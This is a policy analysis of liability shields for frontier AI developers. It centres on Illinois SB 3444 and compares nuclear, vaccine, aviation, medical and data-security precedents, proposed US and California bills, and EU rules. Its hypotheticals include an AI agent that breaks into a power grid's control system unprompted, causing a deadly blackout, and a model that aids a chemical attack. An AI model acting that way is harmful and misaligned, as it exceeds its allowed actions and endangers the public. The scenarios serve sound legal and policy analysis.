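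That proportion depends on the invented numbers. If a catastrophe would ruin the company even without lawsuits, the shield would not change how careful the company is and would at most shift costs from the company to others. If the shield required enough well-checked safety work to make the company more careful, victims would still lose their claims, but there would probably be fewer victims.

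## What liability limits did in other industries

Lawmakers have already limited liability for nuclear reactors, vaccines, small aircraft and several other products and services. Some of these limits gave the public something in return, and in a few cases researchers have measured what happened to safety afterwards.

### Nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the closest precedent for a limit on liability for very large harms. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that the act encouraged private investment in nuclear power by capping what a plant's owner could owe the public after an accident. The act covers malicious attacks as well as accidents, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

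Victims of a US nuclear accident can draw on two layers of money. The plant's owner must carry $500m of private insurance. If claims exceed that, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute. Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum contribution at $158m for each of 95 reactors, plus a 5 percent surcharge, so the two layers together come to about $16.3bn.

The industry owes nothing above that cap. *Senate Report 109-99* describes Congress's commitment to "thoroughly review" any larger accident and take further action, but a future Congress would have to approve any money. The cap was about $10.7bn when the Senate committee wrote its report in 2005, and regular inflation adjustments have raised it since, even though the number of reactors has fallen from 103 to 95.

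A plant needs a licence from the NRC before any of this protection applies. The NRC reviews the reactor's design and stations inspectors at the site. After the most serious accidents, the companies must also give up some defences, including the argument that they were not negligent. The insurance covers whoever is legally responsible, so victims of a faulty valve can collect even if its maker is poor. In the blackout example, by contrast, Illinois SB 3444 would have left the victims with claims against an electricity buyer that might have only $100m.

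The act compensates victims better than it punishes carelessness. If an accident did $10bn of harm, insurance would pay $500m and reactor owners would split the other $9.5bn, at $100m per reactor. The company that caused the accident would pay no more per reactor than any other.

Nuclear plant owners have other reasons to be careful. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71m in claims and legal costs, whereas cleaning up the wrecked reactor cost about $1bn. Because owners pool their liability, each also has a reason to worry about the others' plants. The industry founded its own inspection body the same year as the accident, though probably more from fear of tighter regulation than because of the pool.

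Nobody has a good measurement of the act's effect on safety. The act covers every commercial reactor in the country, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC's rules have changed a great deal while it has been in force. Economists have estimated the implicit subsidy, which is the value to owners of not having to insure against harm above the cap. Published estimates range from less than $1m to more than $20m per reactor a year, and later work revised the highest ones sharply downwards.

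The estimates differ so much because they depend on the chance of an accident that has hardly ever happened. Suppose the worst accident would cause $100bn of damage above the cap. If its chance is 1 in a million per reactor each year, the subsidy is worth $100,000 per reactor a year, rising to $1m if the chance is 1 in 100,000. The size of the accident is uncertain too. In 2016 Japan's government expected compensation for the Fukushima accident to cost about 7.9 trillion yen, then roughly $70bn, more than four times the American pool.

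Congress required the NRC to report by the end of 2021 on whether to continue or change the act, covering the state of knowledge about nuclear safety and the availability of private insurance. Such a review is a useful check on a liability shield, but the 40-year extension that followed leaves the industry little reason to fear the next one.

### Vaccines

By the mid-1980s, lawsuits over the DTP vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had driven several manufacturers out of the American market. Congress responded in 1986 with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which created a compensation programme. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains that injured people file a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services instead of suing the manufacturer. Officials called special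 masters decide the petitions.

The programme is no-fault, so petitioners do not have to show that anyone was careless. If their injury appears on an official table and meets its conditions, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For other injuries, petitioners must show that the vaccine was more likely than not the cause. A tax on each dose pays for the awards, and the act limits damages for pain and suffering to $250,000.

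HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026), from the agency that runs the programme, reports the following totals from 1988 to 1 August 2026:

| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Petitions filed | 30,096 |
| Petitions that ended in compensation | 13,310 |
| Petitions dismissed | 13,360 |
| Paid to petitioners | $5.02bn |
| Paid for lawyers' fees and costs | $0.65bn |

Petitioners received about 89 percent of the money, slightly more than the 85 percent that Ball quotes in his argument against ordinary lawsuits. The average award was about $380,000, and a decision takes two to three years on average. About 60 percent of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

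The totals understate how well petitioners do now. About a third of the dismissals came in 2011 and 2012, after special masters heard test cases on the theory that vaccines cause autism and rejected it. Among decided petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, 74 percent ended in compensation. Manufacturers distributed about 5.65 billion doses in those years, so there were roughly two awards per million doses (HRSA says one).

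Manufacturers get broad protection from lawsuits in return. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the parents of a girl who had seizures after a DTP injection had lost in the programme, so they sued the manufacturer for not selling a safer design. The Supreme Court ruled six to two that the act bars all design claims over properly made vaccines with proper warnings. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that nobody would then ensure that manufacturers kept vaccine designs up to date with scientific advances. Her objection resembles the worry that SB 3444 would protect a developer that ignored a newly discovered danger. The majority pointed out that federal agencies already work on improving vaccines, a role that nobody has under SB 3444.

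Vaccine design improved under the shield. During the 1990s, American doctors replaced DTP with DTaP, which has fewer side effects. The programme has received 3,986 petitions over DTP and 619 over DTaP, but the difference exaggerates the improvement because the programme opened with a backlog of older DTP injuries. It is unclear whether manufacturers would have switched sooner if parents had still been able to sue. The best evidence for the shield is that companies kept making vaccines that save many lives, but this too compares one industry before and after a law.

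### Protection for approved products and recognised standards

After the attacks of September 2001, makers of bomb detectors and similar equipment feared ruinous lawsuits if their products failed to stop another attack. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets them apply to the Department of Homeland Security for protection. If the department designates a product, the seller's liability after a terrorist attack cannot exceed the insurance that the department requires it to carry. The department can also certify the product, which gives the seller a presumption of a complete defence. Plaintiffs can overcome that presumption only by proving that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when giving information to the department.

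The department considers scientific evidence about whether the product works and whether the seller would be likely to withhold it without protection. For certification, it also reviews the design and the seller's own hazard analysis. Under such a review, a frontier developer would have to support the claim that fear of lawsuits keeps useful models from being released. SB 3444 would grant the shield without requiring that support.

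The department has approved hundreds of products and services, but terrorist attacks that lead to lawsuits are rare, so the courts have had little chance to test the act. The best-known attempt to use it followed the 2017 mass shooting at a Las Vegas concert. MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel the gunman fired from, sued more than 1,000 victims to establish that it owed them nothing, relying on its security contractor's certification. It later agreed to settle for up to $800m, before any court had ruled on the defence. The case shows that a shield can give a defendant bargaining power even when its scope is doubtful, but it doesn't show whether government review makes products safer.

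Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 resembles SB 3444 more closely, because no official examines a company before it claims protection. The Act gives companies an affirmative defence against customers' tort claims that inadequate security led to a data breach. To use it, a company must show that it followed a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When the institute revises its framework, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

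Utah and Iowa have passed similar laws. Connecticut's law protects complying companies only from punitive damages, so customers can still recover their losses. Texas gave small businesses the same protection in 2025.

There seems to be no controlled study of whether these laws reduced breaches. Such a study would be difficult because a company with customers in every state still has to plan for lawsuits in states without the defence, and many large companies already followed the same frameworks. Supporters of an AI shield can cite Ohio as evidence that legislatures find such laws attractive, but not yet that the laws make companies more careful.

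### Pilots who could no longer sue

American manufacturers sold about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 but only 928 in 1994. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post by the economist Alexander Tabarrok, blames the decline on lawsuits over planes built decades earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred product liability claims over aircraft that had fewer than 20 seats and were more than 18 years old.

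Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year limit to study what happens to safety when people lose the right to sue. They sampled 20,000 aircraft from the federal registry, followed them from 1982 to 2003, and compared planes above and below the age limit before and after the act. They adjusted for model, age, year of manufacture and other factors.

Among planes whose owners could no longer sue, the accident rate fell by about 11 percent, from roughly 74 to 66 per 10,000 aircraft a year. The drop was almost the same among planes that turned 18 after the act passed. When the researchers ran the test as if the act had passed in 1987, they found no effect, which makes it less likely that planes simply have fewer accidents after they turn 18. Tabarrok reports a reduction of 13.6 percent for the version published in 2012.

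This was because pilots and owners took more care once they bore more of the loss. They flew less at night, wore seat belts more often, filed more flight plans and had their planes inspected more regularly. The evidence for these changes is weaker than the evidence on accidents, because some of it comes only from planes that crashed. To reduce this problem, Helland and Tabarrok looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, since the planes involved should resemble the whole fleet more closely.

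This is the most favourable result for liability limits, but it does not show whether protected manufacturers become careless. The manufacturers had designed and built these planes at least 18 years earlier, so the limit could not affect how carefully they did so. Helland and Tabarrok chose the case because this isolates the behaviour of the people flying. They warn that consumers elsewhere may not respond the same way, partly because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have a lot of safety information.

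The passengers in the railway station could not protect themselves from a chemical attack by being more careful. AVweb's *GARA* notes that under the 1994 act, bystanders on the ground can still sue over an old plane, and a manufacturer that knowingly concealed information from the aviation regulator loses its protection. An AI shield on this model would preserve the railway families' claims.

The act also seems to have helped the industry. Lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from as many as 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001, according to a government report cited by Helland and Tabarrok. Cessna and Beech started making small planes again, and Piper returned after bankruptcy. Pilots' associations had lobbied for the act even though their members would lose the right to sue. This supports the argument that liability can keep useful products off the market. But manufacturers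 remained liable for every new plane for 18 years, while SB 3444 would protect a developer from the day it releases a frontier model.

### Patients who could not sue

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) comes closer to testing whether people shielded from liability take less care. It compares patients in American military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty could not sue over negligent treatment but their spouses and children could. All of them could sue if a civilian hospital treated them. The study also uses the closure of hospitals on military bases, which moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health.

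One study found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from liability reduced spending on hospital stays by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. Its appendix describes about 2.45 million stays between 2003 and 2013. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, a co-author said that much of the effect seemed to come from fewer diagnostic tests. If those tests did little for patients, liability had been making doctors spend money on the wrong precautions.

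This evidence favours a shield more directly than the aviation study does, because the doctors themselves were immune and could have changed how they worked. However, they had other reasons to take care, since they met their patients, needed a licence and worked under senior officers who could discipline them. A soldier injured by bad treatment could also receive further care and disability benefits from the government. SB 3444 provides no such care or benefits for the victims of an AI disaster.

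Evidence from civilian hospitals points the other way. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that patient safety gradually got worse in five states after they capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005, compared with states that made no such change. The two studies may not conflict, since they cover different hospitals and kinds of protection. But together they make it unwise to assume that doctors are equally careful whether or not patients can sue them.

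### Doctors who follow guidelines

A shield for doctors who follow clinical guidelines is the nearest medical equivalent of a shield for developers that follow a safety protocol. Maine tried one in the 1990s. Committees of doctors, insurers, patients and others developed guidelines in four specialties, and the state licensing board adopted 19 of them as regulations. More than 400 doctors signed up. A participating doctor who was sued could use compliance as an affirmative defence, but the patient could not use a breach of the guidelines against a doctor who had not relied on them.

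The experiment ran for eight years, and no doctor used the defence in court. One organiser roughly estimated that the guidelines covered 1 or 2 percent of medical practice. Emergency medicine, for example, had only two guidelines, on neck X-rays and on moving patients between hospitals. Defence lawyers also worried that jurors would dislike a doctor who seemed to have treated a patient from a checklist. Supporters thought that distributing the guidelines had improved care anyway, but the experiment did not show that the liability protection had improved it.

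Oregon later considered a similar law. *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014), a study in *Health Affairs*, reviewed 266 closed claims from 2002 to 2009 and found that a safe harbour would have changed the result in the doctor's favour in only 1 percent of them, about three cases. AHRQ's *Improving Communication* reports that the planning project behind the study expected savings of only 5 percent of the state's annual malpractice costs.

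Patients might benefit more than doctors. KevinMD (2014), which describes a larger set of lawsuits from the same project, mentions 41 cases in which following guidelines would have avoided the harm. But that is evidence for following good guidelines, with or without a legal shield. The research could not show how many more doctors would follow guidelines to gain protection, because Oregon had not tried such a shield.

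A safety protocol under SB 3444 would avoid the narrow coverage of Maine's guidelines, because it applies to critical harm in general and the developer chooses its terms. The shield would therefore be easier to use than Maine's. Maine's guidelines were narrow because they told doctors what to do in a particular situation, but that specificity also made compliance evidence of good care.

### How a publication-only AI shield compares

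The table compares the main schemes with SB 3444 when a developer qualifies by publishing its own documents.

| Scheme | Review before protection | Compensation without proof of fault | Who sets the standard | Accident data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | The NRC licenses each plant | Yes for the most serious accidents, up to the cap | The NRC | Owners must report safety events |
| Vaccine Act | Federal regulators license each vaccine | Yes, from a fund | Federal regulators | Doctors and manufacturers must report certain injuries |
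| SAFETY Act | The Department of Homeland Security reviews each product | No, but sellers must carry insurance | The department approves the seller's evidence | Very little on attacks |
| Ohio data-security law | None | No | Mostly outside standards bodies | Companies must notify people of many breaches |
| 1994 aviation act | Federal regulators certify each design | No | Federal regulators | Federal investigators examine accidents |
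| Illinois SB 3444 | None | No | The developer | None required by the bill |

Federal regulators would examine reactors, vaccines and aircraft even without liability shields, so a good safety record in these industries is not evidence that the shields improved safety. It does suggest that companies can still make products carefully under a limit on lawsuits when a regulator can reject dangerous ones. SB 3444 gives no agency the power to do so, even under its optional federal route.

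The nuclear and vaccine schemes limit victims' claims but guarantee them a source of compensation. The vaccine programme pays $250,000 for a death. At that rate, the 150 railway families would receive $37.5m between them, less than the $900m a jury might award at $6m each, but they would not have to prove that anyone was careless. SB 3444 does not guarantee them any compensation.

Ohio is the most useful comparison on who sets the standard, because it shows that a state can use an outside standard without creating a new agency. It borrowed frameworks that experts had already written and that others keep up to date. Frontier AI has fewer settled standards to borrow, and a company can follow a security framework and still have poor security. But an Ohio company cannot rewrite the national framework just before it claims protection, whereas a developer under SB 3444 can rewrite its own protocol.

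The vaccine programme can revise its table of injuries as evidence accumulates from billions of doses. After a plane crash, investigators publish what they find about the cause, so other manufacturers can learn from it. AI developers would learn less from one another's accidents, because California will publish only anonymised reports on AI incidents and SB 3444 requires no incident reports.

### From frequent accidents to rare catastrophes

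The studies of pilots and doctors are good evidence that liability can affect behaviour, but much weaker evidence about the chance of an AI catastrophe, because they could detect changes only in events that happen fairly often. Helland and Tabarrok's data included 1,778 accidents in 1993 alone, the year before the aviation act passed.

Even within aviation, a drop in minor accidents may not mean a drop in major ones. The 2008 paper estimated that an 11 percent reduction in accidents would save about 58 lives a year, which assumes that deadly accidents fell in proportion. But when Helland and Tabarrok separated the accidents by severity, they found a reduction only in minor ones, though they cautioned that the categories contained few accidents. In the published version, according to Marginal Revolution, major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure also declined.

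The military study has a similar limit. If dropping a diagnostic test caused one additional death in every 100,000 hospital stays, it would cause only about 25 deaths over more than a decade, even if it affected all 2.45 million stays in the study. Researchers could hardly distinguish these from the other deaths in those hospitals. The finding of "no measurable harm" is reassuring about common complications, but it does not rule out a small increase in a rare disaster.

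Small accidents are most informative when the same precautions prevent large ones. If a developer's monitoring catches an agent breaking into one company's computers, it might also catch one attacking a power grid. But small and large accidents can have different causes. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken declining personal injury rates as a sign that the plant was safe, but preventing slips and falls had done little to prevent an explosion. Similarly, a developer could reduce everyday errors in its chatbot without learning whether the model would help someone make a chemical weapon.

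Direct evidence of a shield's effect on catastrophes would take too long to collect. In the earlier accident model, a shield that was easy to obtain raised the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 500 to 1 in 150 for each model. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in 100 releases would be 82 percent at the lower risk and 51 percent at the higher one, so a clean record would be weak evidence of which risk was the true one. It would take about 450 releases without a catastrophe, or 45 years at ten releases a year, to be 95 percent confident that the chance was below 1 in 150.

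## Comparing the alternatives open to a legislature

A legislature that votes next year cannot wait 45 years for that evidence, so it has to compare designs by their terms. The table compares the main designs, ordered roughly from most to least protective of developers.

| Design | What the developer must show | Who checks before anyone is hurt | The railway families' negligence claim | Who bears a careless developer's losses |
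|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, as first drafted in 2025 | A private body had certified the model | The private body | Barred, even if the developer was reckless | Victims and their insurers |
| Illinois SB 3444 | It published two documents and followed one until release | Nobody | Barred unless the developer was reckless | Victims, insurers and deployers |
| Federal RISE Act | It published technical documents and warned professionals | Nobody | Survives, because the attacker was not a professional serving a client | Within the bill's field, the professional and the injured person |
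| SB 813, as amended in May 2025 | A private body had certified the model | The private body | Survives, against a presumption of care | The developer, if the families win |
| Cap with compulsory insurance or a fund | It paid its premiums or contributions | An insurer or a regulator | Limited, or replaced by a payment without proof of fault | Developers up to the cap, victims above it |
| California SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Nothing, because they offer no protection | State officials, plus auditors in Illinois | Survives | The developer |
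| Federal AI LEAD Act | Nothing, because it adds claims | Nobody new | Survives, with a product claim beside it | The developer |

### Immunity for professional tools

The RISE Act, Senator Lummis's bill in the U.S. Senate, gives a developer immunity for its product's errors when a licensed professional uses it to serve a client, unless the developer was reckless or committed wilful misconduct. (New York's RAISE Act is an unrelated safety law.) The bill sets a higher standard for publication than SB 3444 does, because the developer's technical description must be at least as rigorous as those of its industry peers. If rival companies publish tests for dangerous drug interactions and one developer doesn't, an injured patient could argue that the developer never qualified for immunity. But if the whole industry leaves out the same test, no developer falls short of the standard. *The T.J. Hooper*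 involved the same problem, since tug operators generally did not equip their boats with radios.

The instructions the developer must publish include the guidance it gave to people who rated the product's answers during training. Nobody examines any of this before release.

The bill bars most negligence claims over the professional uses it covers, but still allows claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation, and claims over use outside professional work. It defines an error partly as a faulty output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, so it protects developers from liability for the mistakes that negligence law is meant to punish.

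The bill also sets no upper limit on the harm its immunity covers. Suppose a licensed engineer uses a model to check a bridge design, the model misses a fatal flaw, and the bridge collapses and kills 150 people. The immunity would apply even though the victims were not the engineer's clients, because it depends on who used the product. If the engineer's insurance pays $5m and the engineer has no other assets, each victim's family would get about $33,000. Limiting the immunity to claims by the professional's own clients would confine it to the cases the bill's supporters usually describe. Congress did not enact the bill before its proposed start date of 1 December 2025.

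### How California dropped its certification shield

SB 813 began as a much broader shield than SB 3444. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A certificate in force at the time of the harm would have given an affirmative defence against any claim for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The bill set no minimum amount of harm, made no exception for recklessness, and protected businesses that used the product as well as its developer. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer.

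The bill gave companies a strong incentive to get certified. The law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield" and advised companies to include certification in their legal defence plans and insurance.

Oversight under the bill was weaker than it looked. The Attorney General could have refused or revoked a designation but not changed a certifier's plan, and each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry. The committee worried that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself.

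The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill, arguing that courts could already give weight to a good outside standard and that victims should not lose their claims because of a bad one. Business groups also opposed it, even though it offered their members protection. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, and TechNet, a trade group, wanted the state to build on established standards bodies.

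At the committee's hearing on 29 April 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, accepted a weaker clause. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care until someone introduced admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption. A presumption that ordinary evidence can overturn would have changed little for the railway families.

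The bill stalled even in this form. Plural Policy, a bill-tracking site, records that the committee held it on 23 May. It moved again only after McNerney amended it on 5 January 2026, and the Senate passed it 31 to 7 three weeks later, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*.

The January amendments removed the liability clause. Neither the summary of the amended bill in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) nor the later official digests reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* mention a presumption or defence. A note on court costs in the Senate document still mentions the presumption, apparently copied from the 2025 analysis.

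None of these documents gives a reason for the change. The clause was probably dropped because it attracted objections without winning industry support. The Judiciary Committee had objected to immunity in principle, and the Appropriations Committee had warned that a presumption could make trials more complex and expensive. The Appropriations Committee also suggested that the presumption might encourage people to sue, which is odd because it favoured defendants. But the liability clause may not have been the main obstacle. The Attorney General's costs had been another concern, and the same amendments removed that office's job of designating certifiers. The Consumer Attorneys were still listed as opponents later that month.

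The governor approved the bill on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813*. The law gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. A developer that passes an assessment can still show the result to a jury as evidence of care, but the jury can decide that the developer should have done more.

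It is unclear how many developers will volunteer. TechNet complained in January that the amended bill lacked "clear incentives". The Judiciary Committee had suggested that trust from customers and government buyers could be incentive enough. If hardly any frontier developers have asked for an assessment by 2030, the case for adding a legal benefit will be stronger.

### A cap with guaranteed money

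A cap on liability protects developers less than immunity does, and a legislature can require them to guarantee payment up to the cap, as nuclear plant owners must. Suppose Congress made each of five frontier developers carry $300m of insurance, about as much as OpenAI had reportedly managed to buy, and pay up to $2bn into a common pool after a disaster. In the blackout example, ordinary law would let victims, insurers and others bring $9.2bn of claims. The careless developer's insurance would pay $300m, and the five companies would each pay $1.78bn into the pool.

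The victims would recover everything, even if the developer that caused the blackout had little money. But that developer would pay no more into the pool than its careful rivals. Congress could make it pay the first $5bn above its insurance. The five developers would then split the remaining $3.9bn equally, so the careless company would pay $5.78bn and each of the others $780m. The rivals would have good reason to want to inspect one another, though a company that inspects a competitor may also enjoy slowing it down.

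If the fund paid without proof of fault, victims would not need to find the manager's memo, but they would still have to connect the harm to the model. The railway attacker might have learned the same things from a textbook, and a fund that ignored this would compensate victims of ordinary crimes in which the criminal happened to use a chatbot. A workable rule might require that the model gave help the attacker could not easily have found elsewhere.

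A cap on its own also weakens the incentive to take care. In the earlier accident model, the $50bn company spent $161m on safety under full liability, and the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 500. If it stood to lose $15bn of business and at most $10bn in damages, it would spend about $92m, and the chance would be 1 in 250. That is lower than the 1 in 150 under a free shield, but a legislature that wanted to keep the risk at 1 in 500 would have to combine the cap with inspections.

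A single state could set up a smaller version, but it would have trouble making companies elsewhere pay into the pool, and its cap might not bind courts in other states.

### Duties that leave lawsuits alone

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to publish much the same documents as SB 3444 does, but without taking away any of the families' legal claims. The laws also require developers to report serious safety incidents.

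Illinois goes furthest in checking developers' compliance. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), SB 315 requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs. It must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements and assess whether the developer has put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them enough authority. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see the report, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings. SB 315's predecessor, SB 3261, also proposed audits.

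An audit could help victims in court. Suppose the railway company's auditor had found that the company stopped its daily scans of conversations to save money. The families might read this in the published summary and could include it in their complaint. Under SB 3444, they would probably learn that the scans had stopped only if a judge let the case reach discovery.

But auditors under SB 315 mainly check whether a developer has complied. If the protocol called for 50 direct questions about toxic chemicals and the staff asked all 50, the developer could pass the audit. The families' negligence suit would be the only review of whether 50 direct questions were a sensible test.

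California legislators have struggled to pass audit requirements for AI. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, but legislators removed the requirement. The Assembly committee lists several other AI bills that lost an audit requirement or failed, and in July 2026 it reported that California had not yet enacted such a requirement. Business groups had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no agreed standards for audits or auditors. This is a fair reason to give the profession time to develop, as Illinois did by delaying its requirement. It is also a problem for any shield that depends on outside examination, because an undeveloped profession would be deciding which victims can sue.

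Duties alone don't compensate anyone, so the families would still have to win in court, and the developer might be unable to pay.

### What the federal bills would do to state claims

The FRONTIER Act would go further than any of the three state laws by having outsiders judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer with more than $50m of revenue and at least $1bn of AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own framework. The largest developers, with more than $5bn of revenue and at least $10bn of AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. That organisation would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards keep the catastrophic risk of its models below their expected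 benefits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The text does not shield developers from liability or give victims a new right to sue them. It affects state law through section 9, which bars states from imposing new obligations concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the kind of law section 9 targets.

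Ordinary negligence claims would almost certainly survive, because Section 9 preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, and negligence law applies to everyone. A developer might still argue that a verdict blaming it for hiring no outside tester imposes an obligation about outside testing. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) gives that argument some support. In that case, the Supreme Court interpreted a federal statute that overrode state "requirements" for medical devices, and held that those requirements included duties under tort law. But that statute had no comparable clause preserving general laws. The legislature could resolve the question by adding a sentence that preserves tort claims by name.

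A state law that made only AI developers strictly liable could not rely on the clause for general laws. It probably wouldn't need to, since a duty to pay for harm is not a rule about disclosure, audits or reports. Section 9 might not preempt the shield in Illinois's SB 3444 either, because a shield imposes no obligation on developers. But the Illinois bill would stop applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, so the FRONTIER Act could end the shield without preempting it.

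The act does protect the organisations that check developers. Under section 5(q), nobody could sue a licensed verification organisation over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct. Plaintiffs would need clear and convincing evidence, and they could not begin discovery until the organisation had had a chance to seek dismissal. An organisation that followed the act and the department's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The act takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal statute on emergency medical products, and that standard is harder to meet than recklessness. A reckless verifier would therefore be immune, and the owners of destroyed property could not sue even a dishonest one. Trahan's summary of section 5 does not mention the immunity.

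A verifier that earns $5m for an assessment cannot risk a $9bn lawsuit, so without some protection from liability the work might attract only firms with nothing to lose. The department can also revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But a cap on liability at several times the verifier's fee, with an exception for recklessness, would keep some of the threat of a lawsuit.

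The immunity could also reduce what victims collect from the developer. Suppose a jury blames the verifier for 20 percent of the railway deaths. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, and where juries can assign fault to someone who is immune, the developer would owe $720m of the $900m and nobody would owe the rest. A drafter could prevent this by forbidding juries to assign fault to an immune verifier.

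Trahan's revision of 19 November would turn the act into a federal minimum, so SB 315's audits could continue beside the federal ones.

The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 takes the opposite approach. It asks Congress to override burdensome state AI laws and to stop states from penalising developers when third parties use their models unlawfully. The railway families would keep their claim if "penalising" covers only fines and prosecutions, but they would lose it if the word also covers damages in a private suit, even though the developer wouldn't have had to publish anything. The framework is only a recommendation, but anyone who turns it into a bill will have to choose between these meanings. Anthropic's AEGIS draft seems to avoid the issue, as far as published summaries show.

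### Making developers easier to sue

Congress also has proposals that would help plaintiffs. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, settling a question most state courts have left open. It would let people sue developers in federal court over defective design, missing warnings and unreasonably dangerous products. The railway families would still have to show that the model was defective, and they would probably argue about the missing test much as they would in a negligence case. Senator Blackburn's draft and the House draft of 7 October would help plaintiffs too, but none of these proposals had become law by December 2026.

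Bills in New York and Rhode Island would extend strict liability at the state level. The Rhode Island bill focuses on people who never used the model, and its test is whether the model's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done the same thing. The bill suits the blackout well because the agent broke into the grid's control system unprompted and the people who froze had bought nothing from the developer. It suits the railway attack less well because a human committed the crime, and the lawyers would have to argue about what the model itself did wrong. Like any form of strict liability, these bills might also lead a developer to withhold a model worth releasing.

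Weil, who has worked on such bills, would also let courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that came from the same kind of failure as a disaster too large for any company to pay for or insure. The $50bn company in the earlier example has a 1-in-500 chance of causing $200bn of harm. Its victims could never collect $150bn of that, so the expected uncollectable loss is $300m. Suppose the same carelessness has a 1-in-10 chance of first causing a small accident, such as an agent that breaks into a company's computers and does $20m of damage. If punitive damages for the small accident were $3bn, the company would face an expected bill of $300m before the catastrophe, when it could still pay.

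The logic is sound, and no other design here makes a company take account of harm that exceeds its assets. But the jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and an estimate ten times too high would produce a bill of $30bn. The award in the example is also 150 times the compensation, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards far above nine times compensation would satisfy the Constitution. A legislature could avoid part of the problem by setting a fixed civil penalty for such accidents, perhaps on the advice of an agency that had examined the model.

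The European Union has also chosen broader liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If the developer refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court must presume the defect. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A criminal's part in the harm does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the victim. The directive's presumptions make up for what the victim cannot know about the product, whereas the presumption in SB 813 would have protected the developer.

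### Section 10(a) as a rebuttable presumption

A legislature that still wants to reward developers for good safety work could rewrite SB 3444's main clause along these lines:

1. In a negligence suit over a critical harm that a person deliberately committed with the help of a frontier model, the jury must presume that the developer took reasonable care if the developer proves that it met the conditions in paragraph 2.
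2. Before release, an outside body licensed by the state examined the model and the unredacted protocol and found the safeguards adequate. The developer filed every version of the protocol with the Attorney General, followed it in all material respects until the date of the harm, and told the outside body within 30 days about any serious new danger.
3. Plaintiffs overcome the presumption by proving that the developer was more likely than not careless, and may rely on precautions that the protocol never mentioned. The jury may not infer carelessness only from what the model did.
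4. A developer that meets the conditions owes no punitive damages unless plaintiffs prove that it was reckless. It loses all protection if it misled the outside body.
5. No judge may use the presumption to dismiss a suit before discovery. Claims against other defendants, deployers' claims for contribution and claims other than negligence are unaffected.
6. The section expires after five years.

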